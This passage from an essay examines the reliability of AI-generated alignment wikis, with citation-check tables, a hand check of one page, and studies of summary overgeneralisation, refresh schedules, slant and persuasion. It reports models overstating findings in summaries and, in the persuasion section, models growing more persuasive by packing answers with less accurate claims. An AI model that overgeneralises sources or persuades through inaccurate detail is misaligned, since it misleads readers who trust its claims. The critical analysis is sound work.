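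The checks on sources are more useful. A smaller Claude model compares records in the wiki's database with the sources they cite, and the wiki publishes the results, including the bad ones. The May figures come from Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks*, and Longterm Wiki published the April ones in the same form:

| Result | April 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Records checked | 12,194 | 10,239 |
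| Confirmed | 8,564 (70%) | 7,562 (74%) |
| Has issues | 2,443 (20%) | 1,363 (13%) |
| Contradicted by the source | 381 | 141 |
| Can't verify | 1,187 (10%) | 1,314 (13%) |
| "Accuracy rate" | 96% | 98% |

The accuracy rate counts only records that are confirmed, contradicted or outdated. It leaves out those the checker couldn't verify or rated partly right. If we count all the records with issues as wrong, the rate for May is 85%. That is too strict for some of them, but 98% overstates the accuracy. The improvement since April is also hard to interpret, because the number of records fell by almost 2,000 and the bad ones may have been deleted rather than corrected.

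A citation rated "partial" can still contain a substantial error. Longterm Wiki's *Reducing Hallucinations in AI-Generated Wiki Content* stated that GPT-4 has a hallucination rate of about 3%. The checker found no such figure in the cited source, which gave only a range of 3 to 27% for chatbots in general and OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 was 40% more likely than its predecessor to produce factual responses. The checker rated the citation "partial", so it doesn't lower the accuracy rate.

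The 3% figure may be right, since Vectara, the company behind the range, put GPT-4 at about 3% in a 2023 ranking. But a reader who followed the footnote wouldn't find it. On the same page, Longterm Wiki caught a PubMed number (the identifier of a medical paper) that didn't match the study it was attached to, an error most readers would have missed.

Many of the records are also much simpler than anything on an argument map. They include companies' revenues, people's birth years and the cities where organisations are based. A checker that can confirm a birth year may not be able to tell whether Christiano endorses a particular version of a premise.

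### Checking one page by hand

Much of the February page about AISafety.info can be checked against what the project has published about itself. The page correctly describes the chatbot's three main steps and correctly quotes the warning that it will sometimes hallucinate. According to the page, the chatbot uses a human-written answer when there is one and generates a new answer only when there isn't, but AISafety.info's own outline of the steps doesn't mention this. It may be true, but the page has no footnotes, so a reader can't tell where the claim came from.

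The figure of "280+ live answers" dates from the site's soft launch in 2023, so it was more than two years old. It was also slightly low, since the project's funding request that year already gave about 300.

Maintenance is a more serious problem. The page rates it "Active", citing a "global volunteer team" and "paid editor fellowships". The two known fellowships took place in 2023, and further down, the page lists only two completed rounds, with more planned "pending funding". By April 2026, the wiki described the fellowship as paused. The later version is better, but anyone who read only the first table in February would have got the wrong impression of a project that was asking for donations to keep running.

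The page's summary is also less accurate than its main text. The summary mentions a voting system "for answer quality control", which sounds like a way to rate the site's answers. According to the main text, people on the project's chat server use those votes to choose replies to post under Robert Miles's YouTube videos. The model left out these details when it shortened the page.

These checks cover one page on an easy subject, so they don't give an error rate for the wiki.

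### How faithful are summaries?

The voting example fits a pattern that Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) measured in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*. They collected 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of scientific texts, and looked for conclusions broader than those in the originals. Typically, a summary would change "the treatment was effective in this trial" to "the treatment is effective". In a comparison with summaries written by people, the models' summaries were nearly five times as likely to contain broad generalisations. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made them overgeneralise more.

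Newer models in the study tended to overgeneralise more than older ones. All of them are now out of date, so the exact rates may no longer apply, and the test is worth repeating with current models.

This type of error is especially damaging in an argument map. AI Impacts' June 2024 list concludes only that there is "some chance" of a future opposed to human welfare. If a model shortened this to "AI will be opposed to human welfare", the wording would sound familiar, but the argument would be open to objections that the original avoided. A program could catch some of these changes by comparing hedges in the source and the summary, and flagging any sentence where "may" has become "will".

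The English Wikipedia prohibits most model-generated text. In August 2025 its editors made it easier to delete pages that show clear signs of being unreviewed model output, such as references that don't exist. A stricter rule has prohibited editors from using language models to generate or rewrite article content since March 2026. Editors may still use them for translation and for light copyediting of their own writing, but they must check the results.

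An alignment wiki with three editors and no writers would have the same problem that Wikipedia's editors were responding to, since a false reference takes seconds to generate and several minutes to disprove. But it has less to lose than Wikipedia, which has a large community of writers and where anyone can add generated text faster than volunteers can check it.

### Noticing that a page is out of date

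The Longterm Wiki chooses pages to refresh mainly by date. Each page has an update interval and an importance score from 0 to 100. To set a page's priority, the wiki divides the number of days since the last edit by the interval, then multiplies the result by importance ÷ 100. The page on AISafety.info was last edited on 2 February and had a 45-day interval and an importance of 50, so it became overdue on 19 March with a priority of 0.5. The correction about the fellowship had appeared by April, though the schedule may not have prompted it.

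This formula doesn't account for new evidence. A page on AI agents could become wrong the day after an edit and stay wrong until its next scheduled refresh, while the software refreshed pages that hadn't changed. Refreshing all 641 pages every 45 days would take about 5,200 refreshes a year, which would cost between $16,000 and $31,000 at the price of a basic page. A person who spent ten minutes reviewing each refresh would need about 870 hours a year, so the schedule could create as much work as it saved.

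A better method would start from each new paper or measurement and retrieve the wiki claims closest to it in meaning. A language model would then judge whether the new evidence contradicts each claim, supports it or makes it out of date, and an editor would see only the claims the model flags. This method would also find dependencies that nobody had marked by hand.

*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani et al., 2025) presents CLAIRE, a system that looks for statements on Wikipedia that contradict others elsewhere on the site. Experienced editors who used it found 64.7% more inconsistencies in the same time. Without an editor, even the best automatic system was far from reliable. It ranked a real inconsistency above a consistent fact 75.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

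That is good enough to suggest where an editor should look, but not to change the page. Such a system might catch mismatches like METR's conflicting figures for GPT-5's time horizon. Deciding whether a forum comment has answered the corporations objection takes more judgement, and no test seems to have covered that.

### Slant

A model may favour one side of a debate about AI, and a wiki written by that model alone would repeat the preference on every page. The Longterm Wiki is meant to represent something like the typical longtermist view rather than a neutral one. Longtermists give great weight to the long-run future and often worry about AI.

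Anthropic, which makes Claude, also has a direct interest in many of the questions. In February 2026 the home page's most recently updated articles included an analysis of Anthropic's valuation and a long page on Anthropic as a source of charitable money. An editor would normally tell readers that a company's product had written the company's profile, though this doesn't show that either page is biased.

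Grokipedia, the encyclopedia generated by Elon Musk's company xAI, shows how much the choice of sources can bias a machine-written reference. DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* reports an analysis by Alexios Mantzarlis of Grokipedia's pages on controversial subjects. Of those pages, 85.3% cited sources that Wikipedia's editors consider generally unreliable, compared with 53% on Wikipedia, and nearly 22% cited blacklisted sources, compared with 2% on Wikipedia. The comparison favours Wikipedia because its editors drew up both lists, but that is hard to accept as the explanation for a tenfold difference in blacklisted sources.

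An editor could test for slant by having models from different companies write the same page from the same sources. If the pages differ on which objection is strongest, the editor should ask someone who holds those objections. Agreement between the pages would be weaker evidence of fairness, because the models were trained on much of the same text.

### Persuasion

A chatbot can persuade people whether or not it is right. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

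An earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), is more worrying for a wiki. It tested 19 models in conversations about political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. The models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with facts and evidence, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A reader who treats many specific claims as a sign of reliability will therefore sometimes trust the less accurate answer.

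This complicates the case for using a chatbot to imitate Gates's interviews, which could answer the objections of thousands of people at once. If the developers measured success by how many users became more worried, they might unintentionally select the version that exaggerates best. They should instead measure whether users can restate the argument and name the strongest objection to it. The chatbot could also show the critic's own words beside each reply, so users could judge the reply against them.

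### Citations, changes and people

Having a second model check the citations is the most practical defence against false attributions, but it will miss some. Suppose 50 of a wiki's 1,000 citations are wrong, and the checker catches 80% of those while wrongly flagging 10% of the good ones. It flags 135 citations, of which 40 are wrong. An editor who reviews those 135 can cut the number of wrong citations from 50 to 10 without opening the other 865. The checker will catch fewer errors if it makes the same mistakes as the writer, which is more likely when both are versions of Claude.

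Reviewing only the changes saves people more time, provided the changes are small. If the model rewrites a whole page at every update, the reviewer has to read all of it again, and a lost "may" is easy to miss among hundreds of harmless rewordings. The model should instead propose the smallest edit that fixes the problem, along with the passage that justifies it. Somebody also has to review the first version in full, since errors already in it won't show up as changes.

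Reviewers of an argument map should first check the passages that attribute a view to someone, state a premise or mark an objection as answered. An error in any of these can mislead a critic about what there is to attack.

All of this needs a person who stays with the project. In *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, Gooen announced that he was leaving to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind and that QURI would have no full-time employees. He cited limited money for computing as one reason. The announcement lists three programs that QURI will keep running and two that it will close, and the Longterm Wiki is on neither list.
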